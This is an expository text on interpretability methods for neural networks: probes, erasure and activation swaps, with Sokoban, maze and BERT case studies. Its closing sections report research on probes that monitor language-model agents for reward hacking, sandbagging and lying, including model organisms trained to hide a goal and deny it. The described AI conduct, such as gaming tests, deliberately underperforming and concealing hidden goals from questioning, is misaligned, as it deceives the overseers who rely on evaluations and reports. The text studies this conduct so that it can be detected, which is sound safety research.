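Researchers still use control tasks, and the 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as a standard check. Nadaf trained probes on six language models to predict an object's colour, and counted a prediction as correct if the right word was among the probe's ten highest-scoring words. The probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88, but there were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by listing them all. Control probes trained on shuffled labels scored at least as high, between 0.88 and 0.99, and Nadaf rejected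 all six results.

The probe must be able to use the shortcut that the researcher is worried about to predict the random labels. Completely random labels reveal when a score comes from label frequencies, as in Nadaf's case, but they can't reveal memorisation, because nothing the probe memorises carries over to the test. *Have I Seen Enough?* warns that some controls score at chance by construction, which seems to apply to *Reasoning Theater*. There, an attention probe trained on random labels failed to predict the model's answers, and the paper concludes that its successful probe was reading information and not computing it. That conclusion may well be right, but this control doesn't establish it, because a probe trained on random answers would fail to predict the real ones however much it could compute.

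Recent work has therefore adapted the control labels to the setting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes beat the second control by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another, so they detect more than position. A similar control for a game-playing agent might assign a random label to each square of the board or to each level.

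Selectivity has weaknesses too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that seemed highly selective by other tests scored 74.48% on random word labels. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone, because activations encode which word is present and the random label depends only on the word. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found negative selectivity for two grammatical features that depend on the rest of the sentence, because memorising a label for each word was easier than reading the real one. Their selectivity still rose as the language model trained. For other features, selectivity was higher than the real probe's score, because the test contained only unseen items and the control scored below zero. Researchers should report both scores, because the difference alone doesn't show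 how well the probe did on either task.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels, which it transmits in blocks. Each label in the first block takes log₂ K bits, where K is the number of classes. After each block, both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block, so that a label y with activations h takes −log₂ p(y | h) bits. The total number of bits is the description length, which is short if the probe learns the feature from few examples.

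Suppose two probes are each used to encode 1,000 labels from two equally common classes. The first uses 1 bit per label for the first 100 labels, then gives every correct label a probability of 0.95, which takes 0.074 bits per label. Its total is 100 + 900 × 0.074 ≈ 167 bits. The second guesses at 50%, using 1 bit per label, until it has seen 800 labels, and then also reaches 0.95. Its total is 800 + 200 × 0.074 ≈ 815 bits. Both probes end up predicting equally well, but the first found a much simpler pattern.

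On ELMo's input layer, Voita and Titov's probe scored higher on the random word labels (96.3%) than on the real parts of speech (93.7%). The description length was shorter for the real labels, as it should be, at 173,000 bits against 302,000. Accuracy gave the wrong order in eight of the ten probe designs they tried, and description length in none. Description length also separated a trained network (192,000 bits) from one with random layers (294,000 bits) more clearly than accuracy did (97.8% and 95.7%). It therefore shows when a probe scores well only by using a complicated rule or a lot of data. Outside probing, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same block-by-block code as a measure of how efficiently a type of model learns.

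### Separating features that go together

Aliasing affects probes as well as agents, so a probe can pass all these controls and still read the wrong feature. A probe for the coin's position, trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, may be reading the end wall instead. It may outperform probes trained on the raw input and on the untrained network, have high selectivity and give a short description, because all of these results would be the same if the label were the wall's position.

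If the probe gives the wall's position on levels where the coin has been moved, it was relying on information about the wall. This doesn't prove that the network doesn't respond to the coin, because either position would have fit the probe's training data. The researcher should train a new probe on levels that separate the coin from the wall and test it on others.

If we don't know which features are aliased, holding out a whole type of situation can expose some of them. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) leaves entire types of scenario out of training, so that a probe can't succeed by recognising a familiar setting. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that accurate linear probes for visual concepts often rely heavily on features that merely accompany the concept, so the problem seems to be common.

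One cause is that linear classifiers tend to rely on features that account for much of the variation in the activations, whether or not they are the right ones. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reduces this tendency by transforming the activations so that they all have the same variance and are uncorrelated. Whitening changes which feature the probe tends to use when several would work, but it can't separate aliased features.

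A probe's accuracy can also collapse on new data when the activations still carry the information. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. The probes did much worse on different tasks, especially with long answers, but probes trained on those tasks worked well. The activations still carried the information, but its relation to correctness had changed, so the original probes had not found a general signal.

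Another check is whether the direction a probe learns changes a lot with the training set. If it does, the probe may be picking up details of that set. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines a method for detecting whether a language model registers that it is being tested. The method finds a direction by taking the average activations on prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrapped identical tasks in 36 combinations of wording. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Directions from different wordings averaged 0.37.

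A low cosine is not conclusive by itself. A network may have thousands of activations but vary mainly along a few dozen directions, and weights on the rest hardly affect any prediction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) therefore weights the comparison of two probes, w_A and w_B, by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)).

This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes for truthfulness transferred to new subjects, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

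Noël used the ordinary cosine, but the scores also changed with the wording. Across four sizes of one model, the correlation between size and apparent awareness of being tested was +0.94 with one wording and −0.82 with another. Word counts alone separated the test examples with an AUROC of 0.993, so a direction could score well without detecting that awareness. Adding test examples would not fix this. Noël estimates that comparing models reliably would take about nine wordings, even if the models differ as much as published scores suggest, and recommends reporting the score for each wording.

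## Testing whether the agent uses what the probe finds

A probe can pass all its controls and still find a feature that the network does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) deliberately produced such cases in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In one training set, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the answers. Another set of the same size mixed the tenses. They then trained probes to read the tense of new sentences from each network's activations.

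For one type of network, the probe was right 82.9% of the time after mixed training and 82.8% after training on the past tense alone. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Most of the information the probe used came from the word embeddings, lists of numbers for each word that another system had learned from other text. When the networks started with random embeddings instead, the probes scored only about 63%, but the two kinds of training again gave nearly the same result.

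Training on a constant tense doesn't push a network to use tense or to suppress it, so this experiment doesn't quite prove that tense had no effect on the answers. A second experiment by Ravichander and colleagues comes closer. They trained networks to judge whether two strings begin with the same letter, and inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. Relying on the "c" could only have caused errors, yet probes still detected it well above chance. The probes did worse on networks with fewer units, so networks may keep useless information partly because they have spare capacity.

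### Removing a feature

To find out whether a network uses a feature, a researcher can remove it and see what changes. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe to predict a feature from BERT's activations, deleted the directions the probe used, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

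The table gives results for BERT's final layer when the word to predict was visible in the text. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

| Feature | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words correct after erasing the feature | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
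| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but BERT performed just as well without this information. Across the six features, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in BERT's performance after erasure is about −0.09. Six features are too few to measure a correlation well, but there is no sign that BERT depends more on features with higher probe accuracy.

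The result for phrases applies only to the final layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict and erased phrase boundaries from the middle layers, predictions got worse. Probes can also point to the wrong layer. With the word hidden, much of the harm from erasing part-of-speech information came around layer 3, although probes could read that information accurately only towards the last layers.

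### Adding, erasing and swapping

Three common interventions on activations are erasure, adding a direction, and swapping activations between two inputs. Let h be the activations and d the direction a probe has found, scaled to length 1. The dot product d · h is the position of h along d. The table applies each intervention to h = (2, 1) with d = (0.6, 0.8).

| Intervention | Formula | New activations | Position along d |
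|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Add 3 units of d | h + 3d | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 |
| Erase d | h − (d · h)d | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Swap in the position from another input, h′, here −1 | h + (d · h′ − d · h)d | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 |

If adding d makes the agent act as predicted and adding random directions of the same length does not, then the later layers respond to d specifically. But the researcher chose how much to add, and the agent's own activations may never vary that much along d. The test therefore shows that d can steer the agent, but not that it normally does.

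If erasing d does more damage than erasing random directions, the network needed something in d at that layer, though this may only be a feature correlated with the one the probe was trained to find. If erasing d does no damage, the later layers don't need it.

Swapping gives the agent a value that occurs naturally on another input. It works best when the two inputs differ in a single feature. If the agent then acts as it would on the other input, the swapped activations probably carry that feature to the decision. A swap between inputs with the same value of the feature is a good control, because it should change little. Mini and colleagues included this control in their maze experiment, where they replaced the activations in the cheese channels.

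A swap can also copy all of a layer's activations instead of only their component along one direction. This can't show which part of the layer matters, but it avoids the risk of choosing a misleading direction.

### A plan on a Sokoban board

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* combines probes with addition to test whether an agent plans. In its version of Sokoban, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. It can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent has no built-in model of the game's rules and no built-in search procedure. Yet agents of this type solve more levels if they have to wait before their first move, which may mean they use the extra time to plan.

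The agent's network has three recurrent layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is a "tick". Every layer keeps 32 activations for each square of the board. The researchers guessed that a plan would consist of two features of each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or "never"
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never"

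For each feature and layer, they trained a linear probe that reads only the 32 activations at one square. The probe chooses among five possible answers, so it has 5 × 32 = 160 parameters. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. These probes did far better than ones trained on the raw board. Larger probes that also read the eight surrounding squares were hardly any better, so the network seems to keep the information about a square at that square.

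Reading every square this way produces a map of arrows. The arrows usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, with occasional mistakes such as a missing arrow. In many examples the paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Some paths run into an obstacle, and longer ones then replace them.

To test whether the maps improve with time, the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the maps became better predictions of what the agent later did. In another test, a second box and target were at the far end of a corridor, and the obvious first push would block that corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but three when it was 14 squares long. A search that works backwards from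 the end of the corridor would also need more time when the corridor is longer.

### Changing the plan

These results show that the network encodes something like a plan and that the plan improves. To test whether the agent follows it, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels the agent has to walk to the boxes, and in others it has to push a box to a target. They made 25 levels of each type, then rotated and reflected them to get 200. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

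At every step, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent set off along it. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated everything with random vectors of similar length. The table gives success rates averaged over five trained probes or five random ones, with standard deviations for the random ones.

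| Layer | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 56.2% | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 72.7% | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% (± 37.9) | 80.6% | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The trained probes did better in every case, but the random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. A success rate can't be negative, so a standard deviation larger than the average means a few vectors worked very well and the rest rarely worked. For example, one vector that succeeded in 95% of levels and four that succeeded in 11% would give an average of 27.8% and a standard deviation of about 38.

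This is probably because these levels have only two routes. A random vector that disrupts the activations along the short route may be enough to turn the agent away from it, leaving only the long one. Consistent with this, success fell in a further experiment when the researchers stopped adding "never" to the short route, and it fell much more for the agent's routes than for the boxes' routes. Blocking the short route evidently accounted for much of the success in the experiments on the agent's routes, where the results with random vectors also varied most.

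The box routes in layer 3 therefore give the most convincing comparison, at 80.6% against 4.1%. In layer 1 the difference is much smaller, and five random vectors are too few to be sure how often a random vector would work. The results for the five trained probes varied by at most 2.4 points, but they are not independent confirmations, because the probes were all fitted to the same data with the same method and probably found nearly the same direction.

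The maps also suggest that the intervention changed a plan and did not just push the agent off course. In the published examples, the arrows followed the long route four steps after the intervention began, including through squares where the researchers had added nothing. Interventions with vectors that were too short had little effect, and those with vectors that were too long lowered the success rate, probably because they pushed the activations outside their normal range.

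### Reading the plan from the weights

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how another Sokoban network with the same architecture builds its plan. They found that a person can interpret most of its 96 channels without a probe. In the 59 they call path channels, a high activation at a square generally means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. When they deleted what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered the share by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

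Inspecting the weights confirmed that the network searches from both ends. Some weights extend a path forwards from a box, one square at a time, and others extend one backwards from a target. Where a path hits a wall, the network produces negative activations, which spread back along the path and delete it. The researchers tested this by making the negative values positive. The neighbouring part of the plan then survived in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% in the channels for near-future moves, perhaps because negative values there also have other functions. Four more networks, trained separately, had a similar structure.

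The paper is more critical of the probes, and concludes that they find "a predictive, not causal representation". It compares how often each method could make the agent choose a different next move:

| What the researchers changed | Success for box moves | Success for agent moves |
|---|---|---|
| Path channels | 86.3% (± 2.1) | 53.2% (± 2.1) |
| Directions found by probes | 82.5% (± 2.5) | 20.7% (± 0.7) |

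The conclusion seems too strong for box moves, where the probes did almost as well as the channels, but the probes were much worse for the agent's moves. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to the probes using both the path channels and other channels that only correlate with the plan. Both scores for agent moves are low partly because the path channels for these moves matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. These figures can't be compared with the 90.1–98.8% for the agent's routes in the other study, which used a different network and counted whole levels solved by the long route.

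The work on the weights also suggests that the agent chooses the route it completes first, rather than the shorter one. In ordinary play these are usually the same route, because the agent's paths grow by one square at a time. To separate the two features, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and one 7 squares long, each with two squares still to fill in. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares to fill in on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one. This evidence comes from a single specially built level.

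The researchers could not label 21 of the network's channels, and they don't know how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another.

### Activations that never occur naturally

An intervention can produce the predicted behaviour by a mechanism that the network never uses otherwise. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes four activations and answers "A" if any of three hidden units is active. The third unit is active only when h₁ + h₂ is greater than h₃ + h₄. The activations that occur naturally are

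- for class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- for class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

None of them activates the third unit. A researcher subtracts the average for B from the average for A, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds the result to the first B case. The new activations are (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two sum to 1 and the last two sum to 0.5, so the third unit becomes active while the other two stay off. The network then answers "A" entirely because of the third unit, which plays no part in recognising a real A. The researcher could mistake the added direction for the one that normally produces that answer.

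Swapping can cause the same problem, because taking one number from one input and the rest from another can create a combination that neither input would produce. Grant and colleagues looked at three common methods, including adding an average difference and swapping learned directions, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is often harmless, and it can't affect the behaviour if the later layers ignore it. But it may only look harmless in the context tested. In an extension of their example, the altered activations give the expected answer in one context and an unexpected third answer in another. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations from their natural distribution and testing it in several contexts.

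### Erasing too much

BERT-base has 768 activations per word at each layer, and erasing grammatical relations deleted 738 directions, leaving only 30. Deleting 738 random directions was nearly as destructive, so the fall from 94% to 7.1% is weak evidence that the model relies on grammatical relations in particular.

Elazar and colleagues also ran a control for this kind of damage. After erasing a feature, they supplied its correct value as an extra input and retrained the last step of the network. If the erasure had removed only that feature, performance should recover. For the 45 parts of speech it returned to 92.7%, so the loss of part-of-speech information explains most of the drop. For grammatical relations it reached only 73.8%, so the erasure must have removed other useful information as well. Retraining with the extra input improved even the undamaged network by 3 to 4 points, so these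 figures slightly overstate the recovery.

### Pathways that a swap switches on

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a swap can work by way of activations that normally do nothing. Their simplest network copies its input x to its output through three hidden activations:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The first activation changes with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0, though changing it could change the output. Only the third both changes with the input and affects the output.

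Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher replaces the activations' position along the direction halfway between the first two, (1, 1, 0)/√2, with their position for an input of 5. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output the network gives for an input of 5, although the third activation, which carries the signal, hasn't changed. Because the direction mixes the first two activations, the difference in the first between the two inputs has raised the second from 0 to 2.

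They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model, using unfinished sentences in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands something to somebody, so the correct next word is "Mary". They swapped activations between versions of the sentence with the two names in opposite order, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared. If the reduction is more than 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

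| Activations swapped | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| All of one intermediate layer | −8% |
| One learned direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% |
| One learned direction in the model's main stream of activations | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 127.5% |

The third row shows how to detect the problem by removing the part of the direction that later weights ignore. If the direction really carries the feature, this should make little difference. It removed most of the effect in the intermediate layer, but very little in the main stream, to which every layer adds its output.

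Other researchers dispute the claim that such a pathway is dormant. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out an equivalent description, in which the layer contains two active parts whose effects normally cancel, and the swap changes only one of them. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove a general result that holds under either description. If you split a set of activations into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole. In GPT-2 Small, swapping the whole layer had an effect of −8% and swapping the learned direction had an effect of 46.7%, so swapping the rest of the layer must have an effect of roughly −55%.

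Swapping part of the state can therefore have a larger effect than swapping all of it, even if the part doesn't represent the feature better. Methods that learn which direction to swap are often trained to produce a larger effect, so they tend to find such parts. In one small language model, swapping the learned direction changed the output three times as much as swapping the entire final state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the same method to match the effect of swapping the entire state, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend using the full swap as the reference for any learned one.

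### Backups that hide a dependence

The opposite error is to miss a feature that the agent uses. Makelov and colleagues note that language models contain backup components that are normally inactive but can take over when a researcher disables another component. The network's output then barely changes, so the disabled component looks unimportant.

Later layers can also restore what an earlier erasure removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information (12 categories) from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible in the input, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Erasure removes only what a linear probe can detect, and the later layers evidently recovered much of the feature from what was left.

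Using more than one kind of intervention can reveal a dependence that a single kind would miss. Suppose an agent opens a door if either of two activations indicates that it has the key. When it has the key, both are on, and erasing only one changes nothing because the other serves as a backup. When it doesn't have the key, switching on either one makes it try the door. If the agent instead needed both activations to be on, erasing one would be enough to stop it, and switching on only one would do nothing.

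## Probes on language-model agents

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by describing a task and some tools in its prompt, carrying out the actions it writes, and adding the results to the text. This growing text, called a transcript, takes the place of the screen or board that a game-playing agent observes.

Choosing where a probe should read is harder in a long transcript. The network computes separate activations for every token at every layer, and while it processes one token it can draw on its activations for all the earlier ones. A language model can therefore retrieve information from where it first appeared, whereas the Sokoban agent has to carry its plan forward in its memory. As a result, a probe that reads a single position may miss a feature that the model is about to use. One remedy is to add a question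 to the end of the transcript, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in an answer and read the activations there.

Many agents also reason in writing before they act, which gives a probe a shortcut. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) told models which option an answer key supposedly marked as correct, then used probes to detect when a model had given up its own answer to follow the key. On the models where they compared transcripts with and without the written reasoning, the probes scored higher with it. But the reasoning mentioned the key in 98–100% of the deceptive cases and only 60–74% of the honest ones, so the probes may partly have been detecting the word "key". The researchers removed the reasoning for their main results.

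The hardest part of probing a language-model agent is labelling the data. A program can look up where a box stands on a Sokoban board, but whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model takes to be true, which a program can't look up. Researchers can tell a model to lie about facts it knows, train a model to hide something, or write transcripts in which a statement contradicts an earlier one. In each case, the lies and the honest statements may also differ in some other way, and a probe can learn that difference instead.

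### A map of the maze

In a maze, researchers can check a decoded feature against the truth. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on mazes. The model receives the whole maze as text, with one token per square, reasons in writing and then answers up, down, left or right. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time in 7-by-7 mazes and 78.7% in 15-by-15 mazes.

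The researchers recorded activations at the last three tokens before the reasoning begins. They trained a probe to classify a square from these activations and the square's coordinates. The classes were agent, goal, wall, open floor and, for smaller mazes, positions outside the maze. Running the probe on every square produces a map of the maze. In mazes of 11 by 11 squares, a probe with a hidden layer classified 75.7% of the squares correctly, compared with only 39.1% for a linear probe.

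Arghal and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the model encodes the maze non-linearly, but their linear probe could not have drawn the map in any case. Its score for class k at the square (x, y) is

wₖ · h + aₖx + bₖy + cₖ.

For a given maze, the activations h add the same amount to a class's score at every square, so the probe can divide the board into at most five regions with straight boundaries, one per class. It therefore cannot show scattered walls, even if the activations encode every square linearly. A separate linear probe for each square, as in the Othello work, would be a fair test of whether they do.

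The map from the non-linear probe is coarse. The probe found 83–99% of the goals and 72–100% of the agent's positions, depending on maze size, but it also put the same labels on neighbouring squares. The square it rated most likely was on average less than two steps from the right one, even in the largest mazes. The probe was poor at identifying walls.

After the model had reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. Another decoder, trained to predict the agent's next ten moves, changed in the opposite way at first:

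| What the decoder had to predict | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

For sequences of five or more moves, decoding worked better from the activations before the reasoning, though the decoder got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the layout of the maze towards the next action. That is plausible, but 66.5% is surely an underestimate of the information available to the model, because by the end of its reasoning it gives its chosen action a probability close to 1. The choice may just be in the written reasoning, where the model can retrieve it when processing later tokens.

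### Do the actions follow the map?

Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on the decoded map at every step and compared them with the agent's actions. The agent chose a move that was best on the decoded map 82.5% of the time, and one that was best in the true maze about 87% of the time. The true maze therefore predicts the agent's actions slightly better than the decoded map, which is supposed to represent the agent's view of the maze.

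Of the agent's actions that were wrong in the true maze, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. The paper attributes these mistakes to an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than to a failure to pursue the goal. But between 61% and 87% of the actions that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the true maze, depending on its size, so much of the disagreement must come from decoding errors. Allowing several candidate positions for the agent and the goal made the decoded map fit the actions better than the true maze did, but extra candidates can only increase the number of actions counted as correct.

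The researchers intervened by copying activations between runs on pairs of 7-by-7 mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves. Copying a single layer never changed the action in 456 attempts, at any of four places in the text, including the tokens that the probes had read. Copying all layers did change it, though according to the paper's main text only at the maze's tokens or at the last token before the answer. Replacing every layer at the maze's tokens is almost the same as showing the model the other maze, so this result does little to show where the map is stored. The probes show that the activations encode a rough map, but there is no evidence that the model uses the copy the probes read.

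The agent's behaviour alone showed that its decisions depended on a feature nobody had asked it to consider. In some mazes the agent needed a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves led towards the key, compared with roughly half for random wrong moves. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

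Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because it learned this from text about games. The prompt may have contributed as much, since it included a long explanation of keys and doors and an instruction to fetch the key if a door blocked the agent's way. Removing that passage would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Reward hacking

In most of the work that people give to agents, the feature of interest is less tangible than the correct map of a maze. One example is reward hacking, which means earning the reward by a shortcut without doing what the designers wanted, such as by copying a stored solution to a programming task. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, describes probes for it. Goodfire examined three of the strongest open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2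 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common tests of agents and counted reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts. The behaviour it describes includes reciting solutions from memory against instructions, recognising that a task is a test, and reasoning about hidden checks.

The researchers found a direction in the activations by subtracting the average activation on one group of simple synthetic code examples from the average on another. They then searched internet text for the passages that activate this direction most strongly. One is about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another is about an image-converting system that cheated by using a nearly invisible signal to hide information it would need later. Neither passage is code, so the direction represents something broader than the code examples used to find it.

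But both passages describe cheating, and a model that reads them is not cheating, so a probe along this direction might also react to an agent that warns its user about a badly designed test. Task difficulty could also be a confound, because an agent is probably more likely to take a shortcut when it can't solve the task properly. The most informative comparison is therefore between hacked and honest attempts at the same task. False alarms matter too, because with up to 96% of attempts counted as hacking, a probe that flagged everything would look accurate.

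Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that a second language model misses when reading the agent's written reasoning. Probes may also give earlier warning. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained classifiers on the output of sparse autoencoders, networks that represent activations as a long list of features with only a few active at a time. Signs of reward hacking often appeared in the activations before they appeared in the final output, and persisted throughout the written reasoning. Their timing differed between models, so a rule tuned to one model may not suit another. The experiments used only one reward-hacking benchmark.

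### One deception probe or many

Probes for deception have a longer record, and a common way to train them uses pairs of instructions. The researcher tells a model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then supplies the same factual statement as the model's response in both cases. The probe is trained to identify from the activations which instruction the model was given. The researcher withholds the last few tokens of the statement from the probe, so it can't succeed by detecting whether the statement is true.

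In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such linear probes, mostly on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layer and tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, and none of the other three choices accounted for more than 3%. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, instructions accounted for 71.0%.

The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

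| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen after the test | 0.797 |

The last figure is too optimistic because the probe was chosen using the same test scores. Natarajan and colleagues checked this by choosing a probe on half of each dataset and testing it on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between datasets are real. It is less certain that a probe detects the kind of deception named in its instructions. On artificial examples of each kind, the matching probe was among the best three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with three by chance.

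The standard probe also raised false alarms on fiction. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged its truthful answer to a question about the 737 MAX as deceptive. On one dataset of lies told under pressure, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing. A probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697.

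In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) examined why deception probes fail on datasets they weren't trained on. They trained a linear probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B, and it scored 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The activations contained enough information for higher scores, since probes trained directly on examples from a given dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the study's ten datasets.

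They then restricted the probe to a few principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. With 13 to 15 well-chosen components out of 100, a probe trained on the same role-playing data reached 0.929 and 0.832. The researchers needed labelled examples of the new deception to choose those components, so the scores are an upper limit and the procedure is not a usable method. They do show that the role-playing data supported a direction that would have transferred to the new deception. Ordinary training relied on other directions that separated the role-playing examples just as well, which is another case of aliasing.

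Yoo and Skapars tested a partial remedy that needs no examples of the new deception. They had a language model describe what each component seemed to distinguish and rate how widely that distinction would apply. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

Retraining the whole model as a detector runs into the same difficulty. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in training, but only to 0.70–0.75 on others. Combining more datasets did not help. Training on denials of a skill did carry over to playing chess badly on purpose, another kind of feigned inability, which suggests that the detectors learned the surface form of each kind of lie.

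### False denials of a hidden goal

In most of these experiments, a prompt told or pressured the model to lie, so a probe may be reacting to the prompt. A harder test uses model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw or hidden goal. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, made 13 of them from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One kind secretly assumes that the user is a woman. It picks the feminine forms when translating a sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Others invent academic citations or give wrong answers to maths questions in English. The researchers kept only lies where the written reasoning showed that the model knew what it was hiding.

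Cooney and colleagues' best probe, Did-You-Lie, reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?". Its median AUROC was 0.87 on prompted lies and 0.75 on the model organisms. A second probe, trained on pairs of instructions, fell from 0.91 to 0.75. When they instead gave the original model the hidden assumption about gender in its prompt, Did-You-Lie scored 0.90–0.93, but the second probe still did poorly. Much of Did-You-Lie's lower score on the model organisms therefore seems to come from the training that hid the assumption, rather than from the subject of the lie.

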